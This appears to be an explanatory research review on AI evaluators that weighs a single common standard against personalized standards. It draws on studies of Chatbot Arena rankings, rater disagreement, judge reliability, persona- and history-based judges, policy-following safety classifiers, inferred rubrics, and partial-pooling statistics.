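Suppose an evaluator gives yes-or-no verdicts to 100 principals. Seventy hold one standard, 30 hold another, and the two standards give opposite verdicts on some items. On those items, a common standard set by the majority matches the 70 and none of the 30. A personal evaluator instead tries to infer each principal's standard and gets it right 65% of the time.

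| | Majority (70) | Minority (30) | Total matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Inferred personal standards | 45.5 | 19.5 | 65 |

If the aim is to match as many principals as possible, the common standard is better, and personal standards only equal it when the evaluator's accuracy reaches 70%, the majority's share. If the aim is to serve both groups equally, or to do the best for whichever group does worst, personal standards are better, because they match 65% of each group while the common standard matches none of the minority. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) mentions training methods with such group-aware aims, including MaxMin-RLHF. Tossing a coin between the two groups' standards would also treat the groups equally, but match only 50% of each.

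A third possible aim is to minimize the total harm from wrong verdicts. If a wrong verdict harms every principal equally, the common standard is still better. But if it harms a minority principal w times as much as a majority one, the total harm is 30w under the common standard and 24.5 + 10.5w under personal standards, so personal standards do less harm once w exceeds about 1.26. In the code example, the banks have nine times as much at stake as the studios in the choice between fast and careful, so personal standards with 65% accuracy would easily do less harm than the common one.

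How often the evaluator infers a principal's standard also affects who receives the wrong verdicts on disputed items. If it makes a fresh inference for every disputed item, each principal gets the right verdict about 65% of the time. If it infers each principal's standard once and keeps it, 65 of 100 principals always get the right verdict on these items and 35 always get the wrong one. About 24 of those 35 belong to the majority and would have been better off with the common standard. Whether real evaluators reach 65% on disputed items is an empirical question.

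The more questions people disagree on, the fewer of them are in the majority on every one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers while 40% prefer careful caveats, and notes that someone may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If there were three independent 60/40 splits, a common standard that followed the majority on each would fully suit only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of people.

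In practice, a common standard may not even serve the majority reliably. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained a classifier on social media posts that three crowdworkers had each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. It matched the majority's label on 80% of the posts where all three agreed, but on only 58% of those where they disagreed. On about 29% of the disputed posts, its label matched a minority annotator's.

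Many of these disputes were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed on this point, at least 30% of the words that either annotator highlighted were highlighted by both, which suggests that they noticed similar things but set different thresholds. Muhumuza and colleagues also tried a model with a separate output for each annotator, and it did slightly worse on disputed posts, at 55%. But they averaged those outputs into a single label and scored it against the majority label, so this did not test personal standards.

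### One ranking of AI models, or one for each user?

On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one, and the site pools the votes into a public ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) instead ranked the models separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared these rankings with the one for all users.

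With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts scores slightly after every vote, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people and "actively misleading" for some.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The collection covers 20 models, so a user with 25 votes has seen each model two or three times on average. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if all users had the same tastes. The Elo correlation of 0.43 could arise among users with identical standards if about 18% of the variation in their individual ratings were signal and the rest noise. Both methods used the same votes, so the large gap between their results also suggests that much of the divergence comes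 from the calculation. Comparing each user's ranking from half of their votes with the ranking from the other half would have shown how much of the divergence was stable.

Gârbacea and colleagues do offer some evidence of real differences between users. A model based on the topics and style of a user's prompts predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average ranking did. However, the validation group had only 18 users, and the researchers had also used it to choose the model's design.

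Estimating tastes from many users at once shows more clearly what is lost under a common standard. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model to 115,396 Arena votes. Accuracy had the largest effect on users' choices, but tastes in style varied widely. The average user slightly preferred answers with a table, for example, while 42% preferred answers without one.

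They then simulated an evaluator that picks the best of ten AI models' answers to each prompt. One version applied a common standard, the average user's tastes, and the other used each user's exact tastes. The two versions picked different answers 64% of the time, and in those cases the simulated user preferred the personal pick 68% of the time. Over all prompts, including those where the picks were the same, the personal version had a win rate of 62%, where 50% would mean no benefit. The benefit was much smaller when the evaluator had to choose one AI model for all of a user's prompts. For 53% of users, the best model was different from the average user's, but giving every user their own best model had a win rate of only 55%.

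So people's top choices can differ often even though ignoring the differences causes only a modest loss. The 62% may itself be too high, because Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as if it came from a different person. A user whose tastes changed from one day to the next would look like two users who disagreed. They also used existing votes, which end in July 2025, so newer AI models could give different results.

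### When the choice of raters makes little difference

Two groups of judges can disagree about many individual items and still rank models in the same order. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. To avoid breaking ties, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these items, and on 9.2% they named opposite winners. Yet both groups' labels put the six models in the same order. A second collection, in which one of the two groups was a benchmark's own authors, gave similar results.

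Expertise doesn't explain all of this gap. The two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of all items, so two panels of experts would probably have differed on many of them too.

This partly favors a common standard. A company that wants to know which of a few clearly different AI models is best can pool its raters without deciding whose standard is right, because reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out over thousands of items. But switching from experts to crowdworkers still typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would change places. If the models were evenly spread over the same range, the chance of at least one change in the ranking would be 28% for six models, 86% for ten and over 99.9% for twenty.

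Averaging also doesn't help when individual verdicts matter, because a job applicant receives one decision and a reward model learns from one comparison at a time. The choice of AI judge can favor one group of raters without anyone intending it. The three AI judges that Jha tested all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A bank that hires experts to set its standard and then relies on an untuned AI judge may therefore be applying a standard closer to the crowdworkers'.

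### When more than one verdict is defensible

A principal loses nothing under a common standard on items where they would have accepted either verdict. Ordinary labels don't show which items these are, because raters usually have to choose one answer. Suppose 40% of raters consider only "toxic" a reasonable label for a comment, 30% consider only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30% would accept either. If everyone in the last group chooses "not toxic" when made to pick one, the majority label is "not toxic", by 60% to 40%. But 70% of raters would have accepted "toxic", and only 60% would have accepted "not toxic". An AI judge scored against the majority label would be marked wrong for answering "toxic", even though more raters would accept that answer.

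*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proves that even unlimited forced choices can't reveal how many raters would have accepted both answers. A 60/40 split could come from a group in which everyone has a firm view or from one in which many would accept either answer. The remedy is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it.

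This can change which judge an operator selects. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine AI models, judges selected with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the fuller ratings. In a toxicity task with eight models, Mistral Small was actually the best judge but ranked second to last under forced choice.

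The fuller ratings would also improve the break-even calculation. If ten of the 30 minority principals would have accepted the majority's verdict as well as their own, the common standard satisfies 80 principals, and only 20 lose anything. An evaluator with personal standards would also do better, since some of its wrong inferences would no longer matter. But both groups should still get to decide how the evaluator resolves doubtful cases. A platform for children might want to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, while a news archive might want to keep it.

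### Consistency without validity

A common standard is attractive because it treats the same work the same way every time, but it also repeats the same mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms reliability, meaning freedom from random error, and validity, meaning freedom from systematic error, from the social sciences.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured consistency and reliability, meaning agreement with people, in two small AI judges that run on a user's own computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge used one rubric to score 300 short answers from 0 to 100 three times, and nine people scored the same answers.

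| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was further from the human scores. Different personal standards can't explain this, because the nine people agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967. The two judges also correlated better with each other (0.531) than either did with the people, so an operator who checked one against the other would have overestimated how well they matched human judgment. Both judges are old and small by the standards of 2026, and the answers came from GPT-2, an even older model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges. But the same test is worth running on any judge, using ratings from outside the system.

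Even the consistency may hold only when the input is repeated exactly. When Jha showed three newer judges the same two answers in the opposite order, they reversed their preference on 24 to 45% of items. When only the required reply format changed, one judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones 47% of the time.

Human ratings are an imperfect check as well. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement with people is weak evidence of validity when researchers have given the raters vague criteria or a different scale from the judge's. When there are many principals, the operator must also decide whose ratings to use. In the 70/30 example, the common standard would pass any test of repeatability and score 70% agreement on disputed items. Agreement would be zero for 30 of the principals, but the operator would see this only by reporting it separately for each principal.

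## How faithfully can an AI evaluator apply one principal's standard?

In the break-even example, the evaluator gets a principal's verdict right on 65% of disputed items. Whether a real evaluator can do that depends largely on what the principal gives it. The bank could describe itself, perhaps as a cautious lender with old computer systems, and leave the AI reviewer to guess what such a client would want. It could share its past decisions on code changes and let the reviewer infer a standard from them. Or it could write down its criteria, weights and threshold, so the reviewer only has to apply them. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly in separate experiments on different tasks, so comparing their accuracy figures is risky.

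### Descriptions of the person

Early work on personal AI judges often used personas, short profiles listing facts such as age, education, job and religion. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested whether a persona is enough to predict a person's preferences. They gave several language models a persona, a question and two responses, asked which response that person would prefer, and compared the prediction with the person's actual answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

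GPT-4, the most accurate model, averaged 72.5% accuracy across four datasets. In a second version of the test, the models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and Dong and colleagues set the threshold for high certainty at 80.

| Data | GPT-4's accuracy | Share of predictions with high certainty | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 94.6% | 46% | 94% |
| Ratings of chatbot replies | 72.8% | 12% | 91% |
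| Answers to opinion surveys | 63.5% | 16% | 80% |
| Reactions to upsetting news articles | 59.1% | 1% | 100% (4 predictions) |

The Reddit result is the least informative because one response in each pair openly reflects the persona. If the profile mentions a love of the outdoors, the judge only has to pick the response about hiking. Dong and colleagues compare this task to following instructions and doubt that it is personalization at all.

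The paper blames the low accuracy elsewhere on "persona sparsity", meaning that the profile lacks the facts that would predict the choice. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, does little to help predict what they like to drink. One experiment, which cut each persona down to the person's religion, shows how little the profiles contributed. Going by the published counts of correct answers, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 63% to 59% on the survey questions and stayed at 73% on the chatbot replies. One of the two chatbot replies was often plainly better, so a judge with a common standard would have picked it too.

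The model's stated certainty was more useful. GPT-4's confident predictions were much more accurate than its others on both the surveys and the chatbot replies. When it had only the person's religion, it made 10 confident predictions on the surveys instead of 480. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was no more accurate on the surveys when it stated high certainty. An operator could use stated certainty to decide when the evaluator should ask the principal instead of guessing. But with descriptions this sparse, the evaluator would ask about more than 80% of the survey questions and chatbot replies.

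A newer model than GPT-4 would probably get only a little more out of the same profile. Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the survey questions, with the same personas, to crowdworkers in groups of three. The groups' majority answers were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

### Past judgments

An evaluator that has a principal's earlier decisions doesn't need to guess the principal's standard from their job or religion. Using earlier decisions had helped the AI judge in Hirota and colleagues' study, and *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments.

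The annotators read a conversation and two possible AI responses, then chose the more helpful response or, in a separate task, the more harmless one. They could also answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, who judged 100 conversations each, and ten people did both tasks. Three annotators judged each conversation, so we can see when one disagreed with the other two.

For each annotator, He and colleagues used 40 judgments as a pool of examples and the other 60 as a test. The AI judge received one to eight of the examples and worked in two steps. It first predicted whether the annotator would have any preference, and answered "neutral" if not. Otherwise, it received examples in which the annotator had chosen a side and predicted which response the annotator would choose. Handling "neutral" separately makes sense because AI judges rarely give that answer unprompted. The annotators were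 neutral in 44% of harmlessness judgments, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was neutral in only 2% when given no examples.

He and colleagues also varied what came with each example. Some examples included a log of the annotator's clicks, scrolling and pauses. Others included an explanation that the annotator recorded while watching a replay of their own session. The study tested four kinds of example, four numbers of examples and four AI models, for a total of 64 settings. He and colleagues recommend the setting that did best overall, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples.

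| Share of each annotator's judgments matched | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight explained examples | 0.581 | 0.558 |
| Average of all 64 settings | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| Annotator's most frequent answer every time | about 0.50 | about 0.47 |
| Majority answer of the three annotators | about 0.80 | about 0.77 |

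The explanations raised accuracy the most. Averaged over models and numbers of examples, they raised it from 0.489 to 0.505 on harmlessness and from 0.501 to 0.537 on helpfulness. The click logs lowered it to 0.457 on harmlessness and 0.492 on helpfulness. But each explanation took about five minutes, compared with less than one minute for the judgment itself, while the logs took no extra time to collect.

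He and colleagues tested whether the judge was learning about the individual by comparing its accuracy when given that person's examples with its accuracy when given a different annotator's. Averaged over all settings, accuracy was higher with the right person's examples by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The judge was therefore learning something personal, though not very much.

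A harder baseline to beat is a rule that ignores the responses and always gives the annotator's most frequent answer. Averaged across all settings, the AI judge did 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. The recommended setting beat the rule on both tasks, but He and colleagues chose it from 64 candidates and tested only the average difference from the rule for significance. After they corrected for the number of settings tried, only three improvements over the judge without examples remained significant on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

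An evaluator that has learned only that someone often answers "neutral" has learned something like that person's threshold for how big a difference must be to count, but not their criteria or weights.

Personal standards matter most when a person departs from the consensus, which happened in 20% of harmlessness judgments and 23% of helpfulness judgments. On these items, the AI judge gave the annotator's exact answer 36.7% and 36.0% of the time, respectively. He and colleagues point out that an evaluator that always followed the majority would score zero here by definition. However, random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

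The pattern of the judge's answers is slightly better evidence. The judge departed from the majority answer 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator had also done so. When both departed from it, the judge matched the annotator's answer 62 to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But the published figures imply that when the annotator gave the majority answer, the judge gave it too only about 52% of the time on harmlessness and 58% on helpfulness.

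The majority answer matched about 80% and 77% of annotators' judgments. This is an unfair target, because no evaluator knows that answer in advance and it includes the annotator's own vote. But an evaluator that predicted the group's verdict well would probably satisfy most of these annotators more often than one that imitated each of them this imperfectly. The annotators who disagreed most with their colleagues would gain most from a personal standard, but they were also the hardest to imitate, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.68 between disagreement and accuracy.

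These results fall well short of the 65% in the break-even example, although that example had only two possible verdicts. They may understate what is possible now, because the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) date from 2024 and early 2025. The annotators also judged each conversation only once, so we don't know how often they would repeat their own answers. If an annotator would do so only 75% of the time, no evaluator could be expected to match their answers much more often than that.

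### Written criteria

In content moderation, a classifier can either infer a standard from examples or be given it in writing. Conventional safety classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labeled as safe or unsafe under some policy. They never receive the policy, so they have to infer the rules from the labels, and their operators have to retrain them when the rules change.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a pair of freely downloadable models that take a policy and a piece of content as input. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a classification along with its reasoning. The client writes the policy and decides what to do with the result. For example, a video game forum might use the model to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site might use it to find fake reviews. One model can therefore serve clients whose rules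 conflict, and a client can change its standard by editing its policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses multi-policy accuracy as its main measure. The model receives several policies at once and classifies the same text under each. Its answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label for every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
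|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without the extra training) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (without the extra training) | 32.1% |

The measure is strict, so a score below 50% can still reflect high accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies and the model's errors on them were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, and with ten policies it would mean about 93%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so outsiders can't make the conversion. The test is also harder than what most clients would need, since the bank wants its code judged only by its own rules, not the studio's.

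OpenAI tested models on two public datasets, applying one set of rules at a time, and reported F1 scores, which are high only if a model catches most rule-breaking content and raises few false alarms. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data. On ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below GPT-5 Thinking at 81.0%. These models all date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

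OpenAI states two limits. Reasoning through a policy is slow and expensive, so its own system first uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs a closer look. The second limit, which is more relevant to the choice of standard, is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy.

One likely reason is that labels contain information that the policy leaves out. A moderator who has labeled thousands of posts has decided many cases that a written rule against "harassment" leaves open. Like Röttger and colleagues' raters who had only a short definition, an AI model given only the policy has to fill the gaps itself, using what it learned in training.

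Principals may also find it hard to write down what they want. He et al. cite earlier research in which people repeatedly revised their instructions to an AI labeler without correct labels to check against. The revisions did not reliably improve the labeler's accuracy.

Inferred standards can also reproduce the principal's mistakes, and there is no document where someone could spot them. With a written standard, the bank can find the sentence that led to a bad verdict and change it. Outsiders can check verdicts against the text too, although OpenAI warns that the model's displayed reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy.

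On the other hand, past decisions can reveal that a written standard is partly for show. Suppose the bank's policy requires full documentation, but its engineers accept undocumented changes every week. An evaluator that follows the policy would reject changes the bank has always accepted, while one that follows the decisions would ignore a rule the bank may have good reason to keep. Someone at the bank has to decide which is its real standard, because better inference can't settle that.

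### Turning a history into a rubric

An operator can combine the two approaches by using a principal's history to draft written criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question came with a rubric of what the user wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one written to follow the rubric and one written to avoid it. The evaluator had to prefer the answer that followed the rubric.

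Human annotators rated the pairs on a five-point scale. The first kind of answer averaged about 4.9 for meeting the user's rubric, and the second about 1.5. Both averaged at least 4.3 for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so they differed mainly in how well they suited the user.

The best accuracy was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions. In the main test, Ma and colleagues gave the evaluators no information about the user, so this accuracy measures how often a common standard happens to favor the answer that suits the user, not how well evaluators apply personal standards. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes overlap with general good sense. One user's rubric, for instance, called for advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider part of a good answer anyway. The answers that avoided the rubric were also slightly less helpful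 in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0, which may have given the evaluators another clue.

When Ma and colleagues first added the user's most relevant past questions to the prompt, general-purpose evaluators became less accurate than they had been with no history. Most reward models learn from questions paired with answers, so a list of past questions alone is unlike anything in their training. It also isn't obvious how a user's past questions bear on the current one.

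Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model, which they call a planner, to predict the rubric from a user's history and the new question. The evaluator received the predicted rubric instead of the raw history. This reversed the loss of accuracy that the raw history had caused, and often made the evaluator more accurate than it was without any history. The planner had learned from thousands of other users whose true rubrics were available, and many operators would not have such data.

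Evaluators did far better when given the true rubric. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer in 97.8 to 99.1% of pairs, depending on the topic. A second AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B, scored each answer against the rubric and agreed with the human annotators on the better answer in 97.5% of pairs. Ma and colleagues conclude that evaluators struggle because they have to infer and apply each user's criteria, not because the data is noisy or ambiguous.

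The high scores are good evidence that the data are clean, but they don't show that an evaluator can apply any written standard this well. An AI model wrote both answers from the same rubric that the judge then used, covering its points in one answer and avoiding them in the other, so the rubric made them easy to tell apart. The human annotators also scored against the rubric and were not the users who had asked the questions, so their agreement with the judge can't show whether the rubric captured what those users wanted.

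Real work rarely divides so neatly. The verdict on the code change, for example, depended on both the weights and the threshold. Qwen2.5-32B ranked the pairs correctly, but its scores suggest that thresholds could cause errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the answers that avoided the rubric an average of 0.12, while the judge gave them 0.39. If a client had used human scores to set a pass mark of 0.3, the judge would have passed many bad answers.

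Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, describe a method called PARL that needs no ready-made rubrics, only texts that the user has written. It works in three stages:

- A language model reads some of the user's past writing and proposes yes-or-no criteria, each covering one feature of style, structure or content.
- An automatic check tests every criterion against those same texts and drops the ones that the user's own writing doesn't consistently meet.
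- During training, the model earns a reward when its criteria give the user's next real text a higher score than AI imitations of that user.

The comparison with imitations is meant to exclude criteria such as "is clearly written", which would otherwise pass the check but reveal nothing about the user. When Qiu and colleagues trained the model without this comparison, it produced rubrics for product reviews that practically every text passed, real or imitated.

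The table gives the share of texts that met every criterion in the user's rubric, for the version of PARL that also rewards a high score for the real text.

| | Product reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's real text | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Best AI imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| AI text with no personalization | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily separated users' writing from generic AI writing, but separated it from the best imitation by only 1.8 to 7.8 points. The rubrics of a much larger model without the special training did worse, favoring the best imitation over the real headlines. Qiu and colleagues also tried a plain AI judge that read the user's history and scored each text from 1 to 5. It did reasonably well on product reviews, but on Reddit posts it rated some generic texts above the user's own, and on headlines its scores followed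 no clear pattern.

A small margin over a good imitation isn't necessarily a failure, because the imitation may have the features that the rubric describes. The more serious limitation for an evaluator is that people's writing is only a rough guide to what they approve of. For example, a newspaper editor may want livelier headlines from her staff than she writes herself.

A drafted rubric is attractive mainly because the principal can correct it. The bank could read the criteria inferred from its past decisions, remove one that reflects an engineer's old habit, and add a rule that came into force last week. This would also help distinguish error from a real difference of standard, since the bank would be reviewing its own judgments. A useful experiment would let principals edit such drafts, then measure whether the evaluator's later verdicts match their considered judgments more often.

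### Judges that misread what the person wants

Even an evaluator with a complete and accurate history has to work out which parts apply to the case at hand. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) tests this with 403 invented scenarios. In one, a user asks for online-only options and later decides a mix of online and in-person would be better. An assistant that keeps recommending online-only options is using real but outdated information about the user.

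Each scenario has one response that uses the history properly and one with a deliberate error. The AI judge reads the whole history and a single response, then decides whether the response is right or uses what is known about the user too little or too much. Of the four judges with published results, Kimi K2.5 recognized the most errors, 66.5%, but objected to 24.6% of the good responses. Qwen3-32B recognized 32.0% of the errors and objected to 2.5% of the good responses.

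The AI judges were weakest at noticing when a response neglected a relevant preference. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two human annotators each recognized 94.4% of these errors, while the best AI judge with published results recognized 63.9%. The annotators recognized only 56% of the responses that overused the user's information, fewer than Kimi K2.5 did, but they also raised far fewer false alarms.

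Judges often noticed that something was wrong but got the direction backward. In 26.6% of the cases where a response had neglected a preference, they ruled that it had relied too heavily on the user's information. A developer who trained an assistant on such verdicts would teach it to neglect preferences even more. Highlighting the relevant passages raised recognition by only 1.5 to 4 points, so finding them was not the main difficulty. The judges struggled more with a standard's weights (how strongly a preference should count) than with its clear-cut criteria (such as whose preference it was or whether it had expired).

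Liu and colleagues also found that judges did much better when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. In direct comparisons, they picked the better response 89.0% of the time. With separate scoring, the better response got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. Personalized RewardBench consists entirely of pairs, so its results may overstate how well a judge would do for clients like the bank, whose reviewer usually has to assess a single code change on its own.

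An AI judge can also reward responses that only appear personalized. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told an AI model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge meant to rate personalization gave these responses an average score of 1.78, versus 0.81 for generic ones.

Their remedy has two parts. They replace the broad question of how personalized a response is with narrow ones, such as how elaborate or how persuasive it is, where neither end of the scale is better in itself. They also assign preferences to simulated users at random. In one run of the test, users who write enthusiastically prefer persuasive answers, and in the next they may prefer unpersuasive ones. A response earns

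reward = sum over all traits of (user's preference for the trait) × (judge's score for the trait)

where the preference is positive if the user likes the trait and negative if the user dislikes it. Suppose the judge scores every response two points too high for persuasiveness. With preferences of +1 and −1, this adds two points to the reward when the user likes persuasive answers and takes away two points when the user dislikes them. Both cases are equally likely, so the bias cancels out on average. Spohn and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of exactly zero, whatever the judge's biases are. An average reward clearly above zero is therefore evidence that the system has learned something from the history.

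Spohn and colleagues tested personalization methods on two AI models. The best method on the larger model predicts a user's strongest style preference from the user's messages and tells the model to follow it. Excluding ties, its answers beat unpersonalized ones for about 64% of users. When the model received the true preference instead of a prediction, the figure was about 74%. They conclude that inferring the preference is the main difficulty, as Ma and colleagues found with rubrics.

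Random preferences make the test fair but less realistic. Banks tend to worry about risk, and an evaluator that assumed so would often be right. The test deliberately does not reward such assumptions, so it may understate how well an evaluator would do with typical clients. It is a better guide to how the evaluator would treat an unusual client, such as a bank that wants to move fast.

An operator can run a similar check without simulated users by swapping the clients' standards. The reviewer would judge the bank's past code changes twice, once with the bank's standard and once with the studio's. If its verdicts match the bank's decisions equally well both times, it isn't using the bank's standard, even if its explanations often mention the bank's priorities.

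## How far should a personal standard depart from the common one?

Suppose a bank starts using the AI code reviewer and supplies four past scores, which average one point lower than other clients' scores for the same changes. The bank may be one point stricter than the other clients, or its engineer may have scored more harshly than usual that week. A reviewer with a common standard would ignore the four scores, while one with a fully personal standard would take them at face value.

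Partial pooling is a compromise between a common standard and a personal one. The evaluator estimates a principal's standard from a weighted mix of that principal's own data and everyone's, and gives the principal's data more weight as they accumulate. Insurers do much the same when they set a premium for a customer with a short claims history.

*Multilevel linear models*, a textbook chapter by Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill, explains the idea with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses across 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but the data covered only two of its houses. Using the statewide average for every county would hide real differences, while using each county's own average would exaggerate them, because small samples often produce extreme averages by chance. An evaluator has the same problem with a client who has only two past verdicts.

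### The weight on a principal's own judgments

Call the weight on the principal's own data w. The estimate is then

estimate = w × (average of the principal's judgments) + (1 − w) × (average of all principals)

Both averages can mislead. The principal's own average contains random error, with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single judgment and n is the number of judgments. The common average misses whatever is distinctive about the principal, and the typical size of that miss is τ², the variance between principals. If the two are independent, then

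expected squared error = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, find the weight that makes this as small as possible. Raising w slightly increases the first term at a rate of 2wσ²/n and reduces the second at a rate of 2(1 − w)τ². The total is smallest where these rates are equal, which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Suppose the clients' strictness has a variance of 0.25 and a single judgment has a variance of 1. With four judgments, w is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/4) = 0.5, so the reviewer should treat the new bank as half a point stricter than average. If the bank supplies twelve judgments and they are still one point lower on average, w rises to 0.75 and the estimate rises to three-quarters of a point.

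| Judgments | Weight on own data | Expected squared error, common average only | Own data only | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A principal's own data outweigh the common average once n exceeds σ²/τ², which is four judgments here and about five houses in the radon data. If the clients were more alike, with τ² at 0.05, the bank would need 20 judgments to reach a weight of one half, and its first four would get a weight of only 0.17. If instead its judgments were noisier, with σ² at 4, it would need 16. The common standard is the best estimate when principals don't differ at all, and a single judgment is enough when a principal never makes random errors.

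Cortes and Lawrence report variances for NeurIPS reviewers of 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for individual opinions, which give a rough idea of realistic numbers. If those opinions are treated as noise around a reviewer's severity, the reviewer's own record outweighs the average after about five reviews. But severity is a single number, and an evaluator that also had to learn how much a reviewer cares about novelty, rigor and clarity would need many more reviews.

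Developers already use this weight. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to the raters whose scores train reward models, because raters use a 0-to-100 scale differently. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) pools across rubrics instead of people. It corrects an AI judge's scores to match human ones. Five reference examples are too few to estimate one rubric's correction alone, so the method pulls each rubric's correction toward the average. The paper also shows that the operator should stop correcting and examine the judge's prompt if the estimated link between the judge's scores and people's on a rubric is too weak for any adjustment to help.

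### Who loses from pooling

The formula minimizes the average error across principals, so it can increase the error for some of them. Fairall and Glinnan show that pooling toward a fixed center hurts a principal who is far enough from it. At the best weight, the break-even distance is the square root of 2τ² + σ²/n. In the example, this is about 0.87 points for a client with four judgments. If strictness follows a bell curve, roughly 8% of clients are further out. A client 1.5 points stricter than average would have an expected squared error of 0.63 with pooling, compared with 0.25 if the reviewer used only that client's four judgments.

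Clients' standards also don't necessarily follow a bell curve. If studios are lenient and banks are strict, the overall average falls between them and describes neither. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, note that a model can pull each estimate toward what its group's characteristics predict instead of toward one overall mean. The reviewer would then start a new bank at the average for banks. This is better for most banks but worse for one that wants to move fast, because it would have to supply more evidence before the reviewer stopped treating it like the others.

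The formula also assumes that random errors are independent and average to zero. Twelve scores that a tired engineer gave in one afternoon share an error, so they carry less information than twelve scores from different weeks. The operator must also estimate τ² and σ², which takes repeated judgments from many principals. An estimate of τ² from only three principals would be very unreliable.

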